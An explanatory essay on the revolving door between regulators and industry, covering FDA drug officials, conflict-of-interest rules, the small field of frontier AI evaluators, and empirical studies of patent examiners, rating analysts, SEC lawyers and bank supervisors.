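# Revolving doors between regulators and industry, and the independent staffing of expert bodies in small specialist fields

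## What the revolving door is and which public bodies it affects

The revolving door is the movement of people between a regulator and the firms it regulates, in either direction. It occurs wherever the regulated work is technical. Drug agencies hire from drug companies, financial supervisors lose staff to the firms they oversee, and the government offices that test artificial intelligence (AI) recruit from the companies that build it. Hiring from industry gives regulators knowledge they could hardly teach from scratch, but the public has reason to wonder whether an official is favouring a former employer or one they hope to join.

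Patrizia Cavazzoni has moved from industry to a regulator and back. She trained as a psychiatrist and did research at the University of Ottawa, then spent nearly two decades in the drug industry, according to Pfizer (2025). She held senior posts at companies including Eli Lilly, Sanofi and Pfizer, where she led clinical sciences and development operations. In January 2018 she left Pfizer for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), as deputy director for operations of its Center for Drug Evaluation and Research, which decides whether most new medicines can go on sale. An earlier holder of the post had a similar background, so the agency had "returned to the industry candidate pool", as Citeline put it in *US FDA Taps Pfizer Executive For CDER Deputy Director Slot*. She became the centre's director and retired on 18 January 2025, according to Fierce Biotech's *Ex-CDER chief Patrizia Cavazzoni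 becomes Pfizer's chief medical officer*. Pfizer announced her return 37 days later, on 24 February.

Cavazzoni's experience running clinical trials for companies was excellent preparation for the director's job, because it taught her where trials go wrong and what an application can leave out. It also tied her to Pfizer, whose products came before her centre. On 22 December 2021, the agency authorised Pfizer's Paxlovid, the first pill against COVID-19, as Perrone reported in *Pfizer pill becomes first FDA-approved home COVID treatment* (2021). FDA's *Coronavirus (COVID-19) Update* quoted Cavazzoni, as director, calling it "a major step forward". She had good grounds for saying so, since 0.8% of 1,039 patients on the drug in the main trial went to hospital or died within 28 days, against 6% of 1,046 on placebo. A reviewer with no ties to Pfizer could have authorised the pill on those figures.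 The announcement is not evidence of favouritism, and an outsider can't tell from such a clear result how she would have handled a closer one. It also did not identify who made the decision or whether she stood aside.

In Public Citizen's *Top FDA Drug Regulator Returns to Pfizer*, Robert Steinbrook of the consumer group argued sharply that her return undermined the agency's credibility, though he did not identify any decision she had biased. He asked FDA to prioritise senior recruits who have no industry ties and who promise not to leave for industry jobs. Robert Califf, the FDA commissioner when she left, had told staff that she "made an enormous difference on our collective behalf", as RAPS's *This Week* reported. Both men could be right, because Califf was judging her work and Steinbrook was objecting to her ties to industry.

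### Conflict of interest, bias and capture

A conflict of interest is a situation in which a private interest could influence an official or expert judgment, whether or not it does. People accused of having a conflict often overlook that distinction. It is central to *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter in a 2009 report on medicine by the US National Academies, which advise the government on science. A conflict lies in a person's circumstances, so finding one is not a judgment of their character. Most private interests, including financial ones, are legitimate in themselves. Policies focus on money because it is easier to measure and regulate than ambition or friendship, and the Academies do not claim that it corrupts more.

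There is a good case for setting rules on financial conflicts in advance, instead of judging people only by their decisions and ignoring their finances. The Academies argue that outsiders can rarely establish a motive, and that a serious attempt would be slow and intrusive. Most people who depend on a medical decision cannot assess it, and those who can may be able to do so only after the harm is done. Many decisions are also close calls, and whether people accept them depends on whether they trust the person who made them. This argument does not show how often conflicted people decide differently, which is an empirical question.

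Advisory bodies use "bias" to mean a strongly held view that someone brings to the question. The National Academies' *Policy on Composition and Balance, Conflicts of Interest, and Independence* (2021) treats bias less strictly than financial conflicts of interest, which normally disqualify a person from a committee. Someone with firm opinions may join if new evidence could still change their mind, and the Academies may add members with the opposite opinion for balance. The difference makes some sense, since people with opposed opinions can correct each other in argument, while balancing one company's shareholder with a rival company's only adds a second private interest.

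Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator persistently favours the industry it regulates over the public it serves, whatever the cause. Carpenter and Moss's *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), quoted in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, defines it more narrowly, requiring that the shift away from the public interest come about "by the intent and action of the industry itself". That definition suits a scholar who wants to prove causation, but someone judging how a body has chosen its staff will usually see the pattern long before anyone can prove intent. Both definitions require an account of the public interest, which Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests looking for in the statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld.

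Each of these can occur without the others:

- A toxicologist who left a cosmetics company fifteen years ago, with no shares and no pension from it, has been through the revolving door at FDA, which oversees cosmetics as well as drugs. She has no private interest in a cancer drug.
- A cardiologist who owns shares in a company and votes against its new heart drug has a conflict of interest, and his vote shows no bias towards the company.
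- A professor who has argued for twenty years that doctors overprescribe antidepressants, and who has never taken company money, brings bias without a financial conflict.
- Inspectors who have never worked in an industry and never mean to can still go easy on it year after year, because they depend on its data or have come to see its troubles as the managers do. That is capture with nobody passing through the door.

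### Directions of movement and kinds of tie

Officials who come from industry may bring old loyalties, or just old habits of thought, with them. Officials who hope to move to a firm may go easy on it while still in office. Mary Schapiro described this second risk at her Senate confirmation hearing, quoted in the law article *Revolving Door*. She said that staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices US financial markets, might join a firm and leave "everybody to wonder whether they showed some favor". The two risks call for different rules, and some evidence suggests that they also work differently. Makkai and Braithwaite's *In and Out of the Revolving Door* (online 2008) studied Australian nursing-home inspectors and found three separate forms of capture. Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to be less tough about enforcement. Those who hoped for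 an industry job tended to show the other two forms, identifying with the industry and sympathising with firms' difficulties. These findings come from one inspectorate and are mostly about attitudes.

Appointees in American health agencies seem to leave for industry more often than they come from it. Harvard University's *Study counts U.S. healthcare regulators in 'revolving door' with private industry* describes how Genevieve Kanter and Daniel Carpenter tracked appointees at the Department of Health and Human Services, FDA's parent department, between 2004 and 2020. They identified 807 appointees and found job histories for 95% of them, covering the two years before and after the appointment. About 15% had come from private industry, and nearly a third left for it. At the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 8% came from the private sector and 54% went to industry. FDA did not stand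 out, which led Carpenter to suspect that companies pay for knowledge of policy as much as of technology. The count covers appointees in noncompetitive posts, so it leaves out most of the scientists who review drugs, whose careers other researchers have followed.

Moves to industry are more common at the top of FDA. pharmaphorum's *Ex-CDER chief Cavazzoni rejoins Pfizer as CMO* cites a report in the *British Medical Journal* that nine of the past ten commissioners later worked for the drug industry or sat on a drug company's board. Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had vowed to close the revolving door, but under him George Tidmarsh came from industry to take Cavazzoni's old post as CDER chief. Kennedy's department told Bloomberg Law, for *RFK Jr. Taps Drug Chief From Revolving Door He Vowed to Close*, that Tidmarsh had given up all his industry roles to comply with the ethics rules.

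Some people and firms serve both sides at once instead of moving between them. A medical professor may advise a regulator and a company in the same week. In September 2026 Anthropic, a frontier AI company (one that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models), announced that staff of the consulting firm Accenture would evaluate its work from inside, with access much like an employee's. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* pointed out that Accenture already had a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to other companies.

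A tie is any link between an expert and a firm through past, present or prospective work, shares, research money, or a close relation who has such a link. The 2021 policy of the Academies, an experienced advisory body, is one example of how to classify ties. It applies where a committee's work could directly and predictably affect the financial interest concerned.

| Kind of tie | Treatment under the National Academies' 2021 policy |
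|---|---|
| Employment | A current job disqualifies; the member must disclose one that ended within five years |
| Shares, patents and other assets | Disqualify from $15,000 upwards; diversified funds do not count |
| Consulting | Current paid work disqualifies; unpaid advice, or paid work that ended within five years, needs disclosure |
| Research funding | Current funding disqualifies, unless it came on merit and without restrictions on the research or its publication |
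| Job prospects | Not listed |
| Family | Financial interests of a spouse, partner or dependent child disqualify; their jobs and consulting within five years need disclosure |

Despite the gap in the fifth row, the Academies do require members to disclose anything else that could significantly affect public perception of the committee's objectivity, which would surely include a job offer under negotiation. But a member who only hopes for a job has nothing to disclose, and in the Australian study such hopes were associated with two of the three forms of capture.

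### Officials, advisers and evaluators

How much a tie matters also depends on the holder's role. Permanent officials make decisions on many matters at once. FDA's *Personnel Update CDER* (2021) gave Cavazzoni "chief responsibility for the entire CDER portfolio" (CDER is the agency's drug centre). Recusal, or standing aside from a particular matter while keeping the post, is awkward at that level, because a director who avoided every matter involving a company of Pfizer's size would give up a good part of the job. Officials can sell their shares when they take up the post, but they can't remove the interest that most of them have in finding other work later.

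A part-time adviser votes or makes recommendations while keeping a main job elsewhere, so any ties to industry are likely to be current. But the adviser is one of perhaps a dozen members, and the regulator can easily replace a single member for one meeting.

An outside evaluator supplies findings but has no vote. This may not be the least powerful position, because the evaluator chooses what to test and how to report it, and the people who decide may see the product mainly through that report. If the evaluator never runs an awkward test, they can't consider its result. Evaluators also tend to need something from the company, above all access.

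Drug regulation relies on both officials and outside advisers. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States sends FDA its trial results and manufacturing data. Staff reviewers, including physicians, statisticians and pharmacologists, check the company's analyses and write their own assessments. The law requires substantial evidence of effectiveness and a demonstration of safety for the intended use, as FDA noted when it gave Paxlovid full approval, and the agency weighs benefits against risks. For a difficult or novel product, it can call an advisory committee of outside experts, many of them academics and practising doctors. They hear from the company and FDA staff in public, discuss the evidence and usually vote on set questions. The vote does not bind FDA officials, who make the decision. Committee members then return to hospitals and universities where drug companies may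 well be paying for research.

Frontier AI has no such settled system. Evaluators typically give a model questions or scenarios and analyse its responses to learn what it can do (help with hacking, say, or with biological weapons) and whether it behaves in ways that nobody intended. In the United States, a small office of the Commerce Department does some of this work. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and by November 2026 was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Its scientists have examined unreleased models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* observed that nobody in the federal government or the companies has a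 legal duty to act on what they find. Britain's AI Security Institute has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff, but it too lacks direct regulatory powers. Third-party evaluators, which are organisations outside the developer, also test models or review the developer's safety claims. Some are non-profits, such as METR and Apollo Research, and others are commercial firms. NPR found no law that obliges a company to use them. The company sets the terms. OpenAI gave the non-profit SecureBio four business days with its Astra model before release, while a standard adopted by several evaluators states that 20 or more are often needed.

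### The difficulty of a small field

Andrew Freedman, who heads the non-profit Fathom, told NPR that the field of AI evaluation consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield founded the British safety consultancy Adelard and has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government. He said that evaluators need expertise, "and that'll probably mean that their paths, their careers have crossed" with those of the people they assess. A rule that bars everyone with such ties may exclude most of the competent people.

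The eligible pool for a task is the experts who are competent to do it, willing to do it and not excluded by the conflict rule. Each condition shrinks the pool further. Suppose, with invented figures, that 300 people in a country can test frontier models competently and a third of them would accept a public post, which leaves 100. If four in five of those have worked for a frontier AI company, hold shares in one or take money from one, a ban on all ties leaves 20. An office that needs specialists in hacking, biology and autonomous behaviour would then have six or seven candidates for each subject.

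An unaffiliated expert is one with none of the ties that a given rule counts, so the same person can be unaffiliated under one rule and barred under another. In the month after she left Pfizer in 2018, Cavazzoni would have failed Public Citizen's test of no industry ties. But the Academies' present policy would have let her join a committee on a Pfizer drug, provided that she held no substantial Pfizer shares, had no other current tie and disclosed her old job. When the Academies can find nobody else who has the required expertise, is available and has no conflict, they call the candidate's conflict unavoidable, appoint that person and publish the conflict.

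Governments can also object to some industry ties and not others. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns as head of CAISI four days into the job, after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a *Washington Post* report that MeriTalk cited in *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Paul Christiano, who had led alignment work at OpenAI, remained as the centre's head of AI safety, though a general rule against industry ties would have excluded him too. Transformer attributed Burns's removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic.

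Bloomfield's point has limits, because the pool of evaluators extends beyond the specialist organisations. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford University who studies AI evaluation, told NPR that academics, government agencies and civil society can also do evaluations. Some academics take company money too, so counting all of them would overstate the gain. But a regulator that rejects everyone with industry ties and hires people who do not know the work will have to rely on companies to explain their own products, which is another way for an industry to get the answers it wants.

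## How past and future jobs can change a regulator's decisions

The prospect of a job in industry can make an official more lenient, but it can also make an official stricter, because companies also want staff who know the rules thoroughly, and enforcing the rules well demonstrates that knowledge. Earlier jobs also influence officials' decisions, and officials who leave take their contacts with them. Economists have looked for these effects among patent examiners, securities lawyers, credit-rating analysts and bank supervisors, and their conclusions seem to contradict each other.

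### Favours, skill, loyalty and access

The oldest worry is that officials trade lenient decisions for jobs. Economists usually trace it to George Stigler's 1971 work on how industries turn regulation to their own advantage. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, argue that officials and firms can collude without anyone proposing a trade, by watching how earlier officials fared and following the industry's norms. This leaves no explicit agreement for investigators to find. The official may not even think of leniency as a favour, since most people try not to annoy someone they will soon ask for work.

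If officials behave like this, their leniency should go to the firms that later hire them, or that plausibly might have. It should also grow when firms are recruiting and when the official is close to leaving. A 1986 study by Cohen found a similar pattern at the Federal Communications Commission, the US broadcasting and telephone regulator. Commissioners who later worked in the industry supported it more in their final year of voting, according to *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014).

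The rival theory is that job prospects make officials stricter. In a 1995 model by the economist Yeon-Koo Che, officials can spend their time building technical expertise or connections, and the better choice depends on what employers will pay for. The economist Salant suggested in the same year that officials might enforce rules aggressively to show their competence. DeHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, call this the "human capital" hypothesis and contrast it with "rent seeking", meaning leniency to win favour. If the human-capital hypothesis is right, officials who later leave for industry should be tougher or more accurate with firms in general than colleagues who stay. In 2024, Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang suggested, based on the careers of senior American regulators, that these officials regulate and enforce actively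 to signal their competence to future employers.

An official who writes rules can also make them complicated so that firms later have to hire someone who understands them. Lucca and colleagues call this "regulatory schooling". If it happens, rules would grow more elaborate without protecting anyone better, and the people who know them best would then leave. This is hard to measure, so Lucca and colleagues used the intensity of enforcement as a rough stand-in for complexity.

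Loyalty to a past employer should follow a different pattern, because it does not depend on the job market. It should be strongest when the official arrives and weaken as the old job recedes. Texas McCombs' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?* describes research which found that favouritism towards a former employer did fade over time. Officials may also be sympathetic to a whole industry. *A Regulator's Career Option* (2026) summarises 2023 research on European bank supervisors, which found that having former financial executives on supervisory boards was associated with lower regulatory capital (the cushion that banks must hold against losses) and faster bank growth before the euro area centralised its bank supervision. The executives may not have caused this, since a country with a relaxed attitude to banks might well both appoint bankers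 and require less capital.

People can also pick up an industry's outlook without having worked in it. ProMarket described how lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) deal constantly with the attorneys who defend companies and hardly ever with those who sue on behalf of investors. The SEC lawyers hear one side's opinion of investor lawsuits and may come to share it. This influence is the hardest to detect from inside an agency, because if everyone has absorbed the same view, nobody is left to compare them with. A researcher would need to compare the staff with those of a second agency that has different contacts, or with outsiders willing to judge the same cases.

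A former official can sell access to old colleagues, which puts the decisions of those still in office at risk. Donald Shaw reported in Sludge's *Revolving Door* of July 2026 that a five-month-old natural gas company was paying $380,000 a quarter for a lobbyist who had run oil and gas leasing policy at the Interior Department until that spring. Former SEC staff must notify the agency when they represent clients before it within two years of leaving. Chicago Booth's *Should We Stop the Revolving Door?* reports that the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, counted 789 such notices over five years, some filed within days of departure. Companies may also hire former officials with future governments in mind. By September 2026, the campaign group Revolving Door Project (2026) had tracked more than 100 former senior Biden officials to AI companies, and described them as likely to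 hold power under the next Democratic president. None of this evidence shows that anyone got a more favorable decision.

Researchers could separate access from expertise by looking at a firm's results after it hires a former official. If the firm is buying access, its results should improve mainly on matters that the official's old colleagues handle, and the gain should end when those colleagues leave. A firm that has learned to prepare better applications should do better with any reviewer. Katic (2024), in *Caught in the Revolving Door*, argues that the regulatory advantage is fleeting, but either explanation could account for that, since knowledge of the rules also goes out of date. Investors evidently value such hires. *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (2017) found that financial firms' shares rose by an average of 0.6% relative to their industry on the day they announced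 that they had hired a former regulator, and that other changes among their top three executives brought no such gain. Either favours or expertise could explain the rise.

Public contracts offer more direct evidence of a cost. Logan Emery and Mara Faccio found that appointments of former regulators raised the cost of government contracts by $30 billion, according to ProMarket's *New Research Shows the Revolving Door Costs Taxpayers Billions* (2025). They found little sign that the jobs were given in return for favours, so taxpayers can evidently lose money without such deals.

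### What the public may gain

Defenders of the revolving door argue that regulators gain knowledge from industry recruits and that firms also gain knowledge from the former regulators they hire. A bank that hires a former supervisor may stop making mistakes it had not recognized. *The FDA Revolving Door* (Yang, 2023) found something similar in medicine, where firms that hired junior drug reviewers later had better-quality drugs.

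Recruitment is perhaps the strongest argument for letting regulators move to industry. Public agencies usually pay less than the firms they regulate, and able young people may accept the lower salary in return for training that industry will reward. If an agency barred its staff from later industry jobs, it would have to pay more or take weaker candidates. However, the agency loses experience when staff leave, and it must keep training replacements. Lucca and colleagues found that better-educated bank regulators left sooner, and that stays had become shorter. About 88% of people who started in 1988 spent three years or more in regulation, compared with 64% of those who started twenty years later.

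### A simple model of the official's choice

The competing theories fit into one inequality. For an official who cares only about money, leniency pays if:

(rise in the chance of a job offer) × (pay gain per year) × (years in the new job) > (chance of detection) × (penalty)

A hypothetical official earns $100,000 and could earn $160,000 at a firm. The 2024 revision of *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) gives a similar gap for patent work, where a junior examiner can make about $104,000 and a starting patent attorney up to $160,000. The other numbers in this example are invented: a lenient decision raises the chance of an offer by 5 percentage points, the official would stay in the new job for five years, the chance of detection is 2%, and detection would cost the official $400,000 in lost salary, pension and reputation.

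- Expected gain: 0.05 × $60,000 × 5 = $15,000
- Expected cost: 0.02 × $400,000 = $8,000

Leniency pays by $7,000. It would stop paying if the chance of detection rose above 3.75%, because 0.0375 × $400,000 is $15,000.

Now suppose the firm wants skilled staff and takes a lenient decision as a sign that the official missed something. Leniency then lowers the chance of an offer by 5 percentage points. The left side becomes −$15,000, and the official would lose by being lenient even if nobody could detect it. If a rigorous decision raises the chance by the same 5 points, it is worth $15,000 to the official, less the value they put on the extra evenings of work. The salary on offer is the same in both cases. A higher salary therefore strengthens whichever incentive already exists, and knowing only that industry pays well isn't enough to predict which way officials will lean.

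Firms can also want different things. Suppose ten companies might hire the official. A favour to one raises the chance of an offer there by 5 points but lowers it by 1 point at each of the other nine as they hear of it. The net change is −4 points, worth −$12,000, so the favour is not worth doing. With only three possible employers, the net change is +3 points, worth $9,000, and the favour is barely worth doing. (Adding the chances is an approximation, but a fair one when they are small.) By this estimate, a specialist field with a handful of employers is more exposed to such favours, unless news travels so fast among them that a reputation for softness lowers the chance of an offer by more than 1 point.

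The formula leaves out conscience and professional pride, which restrain many people. It also assumes that someone might detect the leniency, but the silent collusion that De Chiara and Schwarz describe would bring the chance of detection close to zero. Any gain would then tempt a person whom nothing else restrains.

*A Regulator's Career Option* treats the prospective job as a kind of financial option on the regulated firm. The official can hope for a very well-paid job there if the firm flourishes, and loses only that prospect if it fails. The official therefore has reason to tolerate a gamble by the firm, since a large success would make the job more valuable, while the harm from a disaster would fall mostly on other people. This is theory, and the best evidence on how officials behave comes from records of their decisions.

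### Patent examiners and the firms that hire them

The US Patent and Trademark Office employs thousands of examiners, who decide whether to grant patents. It recruits most of them straight from university. Law firms prepare most applications, and many of these firms like to hire former examiners. The cover page of each letter from the office names both the examiner and the law firm, so each knows who the other is. Supervisors must review the examiners' decisions, but Tabakovic and Wollmann describe their approval as mostly a "rubber stamp".

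Tabakovic and Wollmann linked just over one million patent applications, filed between late 2001 and the end of 2015, to the examiners who handled them, then used rosters of licensed patent practitioners to trace where departing examiners went. About 63% of the applications succeeded. Examiners' grant rate was 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points higher for law firms that later hired them, a relative increase of 12.6% to 17.6%. The patent office assigns applications almost at random within narrow technical units, so examiners could not simply pick easy applications from firms they liked. The lower estimate also adjusts for each examiner's overall leniency and each firm's usual success rate, so neither can explain it.

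That still leaves an innocent possibility. An examiner might come to admire a particular firm's applications, grant more of them because they are good, and apply to the firm for the same reason. Tabakovic and Wollmann checked this in several ways:

- They looked at firms that had not hired the examiner but shared a postcode with the one that did, on the theory that people choose jobs largely by location. These neighbours got 5 percentage points more grants.
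- They compared good and bad years for the job market. The extra generosity to future employers averaged 7.4 points when private-sector job growth was weak and 16 points when it was strong.
- They found that examiners who later left were more generous to firms near their old universities, which is also where they tended to find work. Examiners who stayed at the office showed no such preference.

The university test is the cleanest of the three because an examiner's education came before any of the decisions, so the decisions can't have affected it. None of the tests proves what an examiner was thinking, but admiration for good applications doesn't explain why the favour would grow during a hiring boom.

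The favoured patents were also worse. Later patents cited them 21% to 27% less often, and citations are a common if imperfect measure of an invention's importance. Examiners normally make applicants narrow their claims, which adds about 65 words to the shortest independent claim, but the increase was 11.5 to 13.9 words smaller for a future employer. Outside this favoured group, examiners who later left did rather good work, and their patents received about 6% to 9% more citations than those of their colleagues. Tabakovic and Wollmann do not conclude that the government should restrict examiners' later jobs, since the prospect of such a job may induce much of their effort.

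### Credit-rating analysts

Rating agencies are private companies that grade how likely borrowers are to repay. Their analysts are not public officials, but investors rely on their grades, and a generous grade can save a borrower a lot of money. Analysts often leave to work for firms whose debt they have rated.

Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, compared the ratings that such analysts gave with those of benchmark agencies. They used a difference-in-differences design to test whether the gap between the two agencies' ratings changed as the analyst's move approached. Both agencies can see real changes in the firm's finances, so the effects of those changes largely cancel out. Analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers before switching jobs, but there was no evidence that they did so for the other firms they rated. The effect was modest, about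 a tenth of a standard deviation in the ratings, according to Tabakovic and Wollmann.

Kempf (2019), in *The Job Rating Game*, found more favourable evidence. She followed 245 analysts at Moody's and 24,406 ratings they issued between 2000 and 2009 on securitised debt, which banks create by bundling loans and selling shares in the bundle. She measured each rating's accuracy by how a separate team at Moody's later corrected it. Prestigious investment banks eventually hired 27% of the analysts. An analyst one standard deviation more accurate than the average for similar work was 78%, or 5.5 percentage points, more likely to move to a prestigious underwriting bank.

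That could mean only that good analysts get good jobs. To test whether the prospect of a job makes analysts work better, Kempf needed events that changed their prospects without changing the analysts themselves. She used sudden shifts in investment banks' demand for staff and, separately, the departures of colleagues who had started in the same year but rated different products. The two methods gave similar results. A one-standard-deviation rise in the likelihood of a move to a bank improved accuracy by 38% to 44%. These estimates are causal only if the shifts in demand and the departures affected accuracy solely through job prospects. Nobody can fully verify that, but the agreement between two different methods is reassuring.

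Even so, Kempf found that analysts benefited from doing favours for particular banks. Optimism about one bank's deals raised an analyst's chance of a job at that bank, though it did not help their prospects in general. This closely resembles the model with several employers, where a favour earns goodwill only from the employer who receives it. She concludes that a broad ban on moves to banks would probably reduce analysts' effort more than a ban limited to firms they had recently rated.

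### SEC lawyers and bank supervisors

DeHaan and colleagues studied 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases of false accounting between 1990 and 2007. By the end of the data, 58% were still at the agency, 31% had left for private law firms and 11% had gone elsewhere. The researchers looked at the damages, whether the lawyer referred the case for criminal prosecution, and whether the charges named the chief executive. Counting victories would have revealed little, since 93% of the cases settled.

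SEC lawyers who left for private firms won higher damages in cases that involved damages, but otherwise did not differ from their colleagues. The pattern was clearer among those who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC. Moving from the middle of the range of such specialisation to the 75th percentile was associated with 28% higher damages. Criminal proceedings were also 6.8% more likely, and charges against the chief executive 7.4% more likely. It makes sense that these firms would want to hire the lawyers who had given them the most trouble. But some outcomes were weaker among lawyers based in Washington and among those who joined firms with many former SEC staff. Lawyers who had come to the SEC from private practice were neither softer nor tougher than others, which is some evidence that they did not bring loyalties from their earlier jobs, although that sample was small.

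The study's main weakness is that it begins after the SEC has filed charges. A lawyer who wanted to please a future employer would surely do better to drop an investigation than to go easy in court, and the agency doesn't publish the names of people it investigated but did not charge. Michael Smallberg of the Project On Government Oversight raised much the same objection in The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*, saying his group had found contacts between current and former staff "long before an investigation got to the litigation stage". The study also compares different lawyers. The researchers allowed for elite law degrees and experience, but the best litigators may simply have been tough by temperament. In *Revolving Elites*, Cox and Thomas (2019) judged the research on SEC staff inconclusive, which seems right.

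Lucca and colleagues used a larger dataset, but one less closely tied to individual decisions. They gathered about 35,000 online CVs of current and former US bank regulators and compared staff movements with the number of severe enforcement actions in each state and year. More regulators moved to banks when enforcement was harsh, the opposite of what would be expected if they were trading leniency for jobs. More people also entered regulation at those times, which fits the idea that people join to learn the rules and leave to sell that knowledge. But the pattern could also arise because banks in trouble need help dealing with regulators, regardless of how the people they hire behaved in office. Lucca and colleagues call their test "admittedly naïve" and do not claim to rule out distortions at a finer level.

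### Newer evidence from federal payrolls

US law restricts what federal employees may do after leaving government if their base salary passes a threshold, so officials who want to keep a future job open have a reason to stay just under it. Joseph Kalmenovitz, Siddharth Vij and Kairong Xiao used this threshold to detect the incentive before anyone leaves. In payroll data on 22 million federal employees, they found salaries bunched just below the line, mainly at agencies with broad regulatory powers (*Closing the Revolving Door*, 2023). The 2025 version, *A Regulator's Career Option*, reports that 49% of regulators responded to the incentive at powerful agencies with weak political supervision and frequent dealings with high-paying industries. They gave up 7.4% of their potential wage to do so, or about $11,000 for someone who could earn $150,000.

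The bunching is good evidence that officials value outside jobs and plan for them, because it is hard to think of another reason to turn down money at exactly that point. The evidence that the incentive makes them more lenient is weaker. Regulators who responded to it opened fewer enforcement actions and issued rules that cost firms less to follow, but they may differ from their colleagues in other ways, and rules that cost less are sometimes better.

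The same research weakens the argument that restrictions deter recruits. Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door* estimates that tighter restrictions would reduce the supply of labour to the public sector by 0.14%. But that is an average over a very large workforce, and a few dozen specialists with well-paid offers elsewhere might react much more strongly.

### Why the studies disagree

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) argues that the revolving door covers more than one practice, and the evidence supports this. Much of the apparent conflict between studies arises because researchers asked different questions. Some compared how an official treated one firm with how the same official treated others, while others compared people who left with people who stayed.

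| Study | Treatment of the future employer | The leaver's work in general |
|---|---|---|
| Tabakovic and Wollmann, patent examiners | More grants, and weaker patents | More grants, but better-cited patents |
| Cornaggia and colleagues, rating analysts | Inflated ratings | No sign of inflation for other firms |
| Kempf, rating analysts | Optimism about a bank's deals raises the chance of a job there | More accurate |
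| DeHaan and colleagues, SEC lawyers | Mostly no softening; some in particular groups | Tougher among those who join specialist firms |
| Lucca and colleagues, bank regulators | Not measured | More departures when enforcement is intense |

Any favours would appear in the middle column, and the most detailed studies in that column found them. The results in the right-hand column mostly support the revolving door. An official can be a better-than-average regulator overall and still make an exception for one firm, which an average across all of that official's work would hide.

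The effect also depends on whether anyone checks the work. Moody's analysts knew that a separate team would revisit their ratings, and SEC lawyers argued their cases in front of firms that might hire them. Patent examiners worked largely unsupervised, and granting a patent that should have failed seldom embarrasses the examiner. Officials gain less from showing their skill through rigorous work when nobody will notice it, and they also risk less by doing a firm a favour.

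The patent study and Kempf's study provide the strongest evidence of causation, because near-random assignment and outside changes in hiring partly approximated an experiment. The study by Cornaggia and colleagues provides slightly weaker evidence. The studies of SEC lawyers and bank regulators report associations that are evidence against crude, universal favour-trading but can't rule it out in particular cases.

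### Signs that a body is under influence

Few small bodies make enough decisions to repeat these tests on themselves. To detect a rise in approvals from 63% to 72%, about the size of the patent effect, a researcher would need roughly 420 decisions in each of two groups (for an 80% chance of finding the difference at the 5% significance level). An office that makes thirty decisions a year would take about 28 years to make those 840 decisions. Anyone judging such an office has to rely on cruder signs, all of which can be misleading.

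- An official treats one firm more gently than similar firms and later joins it. This is the most telling sign, but the official may have admired the firm's work for good reasons and applied there because of it.
- Decisions grow softer in an official's last year. People on their way out often hand difficult cases to a successor, and the easy ones that remain will make them look lenient.
- Enforcement falls after the body recruits from industry. Firms may be behaving better, possibly because the recruits know where to look and the firms are aware of it.
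- Many staff leave for industry. Departures can rise when enforcement is tough, as they did among bank regulators, and a body that never loses anyone may employ people whom nobody else wants.
- Rules become more elaborate, and the officials who wrote them leave to advise firms on them. The technology may have become more complicated in the meantime, and the authors of a rule would be natural advisers on it however plainly they had written it.
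- A firm does better after it hires a former official. It may have learned to submit better applications, so the thing to check is whether it also does better with reviewers who never worked with its new employee.

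## Deciding which advisers with company ties may take part

A regulator usually has to decide whether to trust an adviser before that adviser has voted on anything, so it relies on what the adviser discloses. FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the European Union, both ask advisers to declare their ties and compare those ties with the product under review, but they can still reach different decisions about the same person.

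### From declaration to decision

The declaration covers jobs, consultancies, shares, research money and the interests of close relatives. Officials then ask whether any of these is relevant to the meeting. A surgeon who owns shares in a maker of knee implants has nothing to gain from a vote on an asthma inhaler, but a shareholder in a rival inhaler company has something to gain, even though that company hasn't applied for anything. Such a tie is easy to miss because the rival's name may not appear on the agenda.

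If a tie matters, officials can exclude the adviser from the body or ask the adviser to recuse themselves from the one matter it affects. They can also let the adviser answer questions and then leave before the committee deliberates. Divestment, which means selling the shares or giving up the interest, removes some conflicts completely. If the committee badly needs the person, some agencies can grant a waiver, which is formal permission to take part despite the conflict. Exclusion is the easiest course to defend in public, but it deprives the committee of the adviser's knowledge at every meeting, including the many where the tie is irrelevant.

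The procedure depends on honest declarations. Under the policy it adopted in December 2024, the European Medicines Agency (2024) publishes every expert's declaration and CV online, so a journalist or a disappointed applicant can look for omissions. It also has a "breach of trust" procedure for experts who leave things out.

### The American rules

Outside experts on FDA committees mostly serve as special government employees, who work for the government part-time or briefly. FDA requires them to disclose financial conflicts, according to *FDA Advisory Committees and Industry-Funded Patient Advocacy* in the Yale Journal on Regulation. A criminal law, section 208 of title 18 of the US Code, forbids them to take part in a particular matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances. The law also covers effects on the finances of a spouse, a minor child, an employer or a company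 with which the adviser is negotiating a job.

A federal regulation on impartiality, 5 CFR 2635.502, covers certain relationships even when they give the adviser no financial stake in the outcome. It applies, for instance, when a company that the adviser worked for or advised within the past year is a party to the matter. If a reasonable person who knew the facts would question the adviser's impartiality, the adviser should stay out of the matter unless the agency decides that its need for the adviser outweighs the concern.

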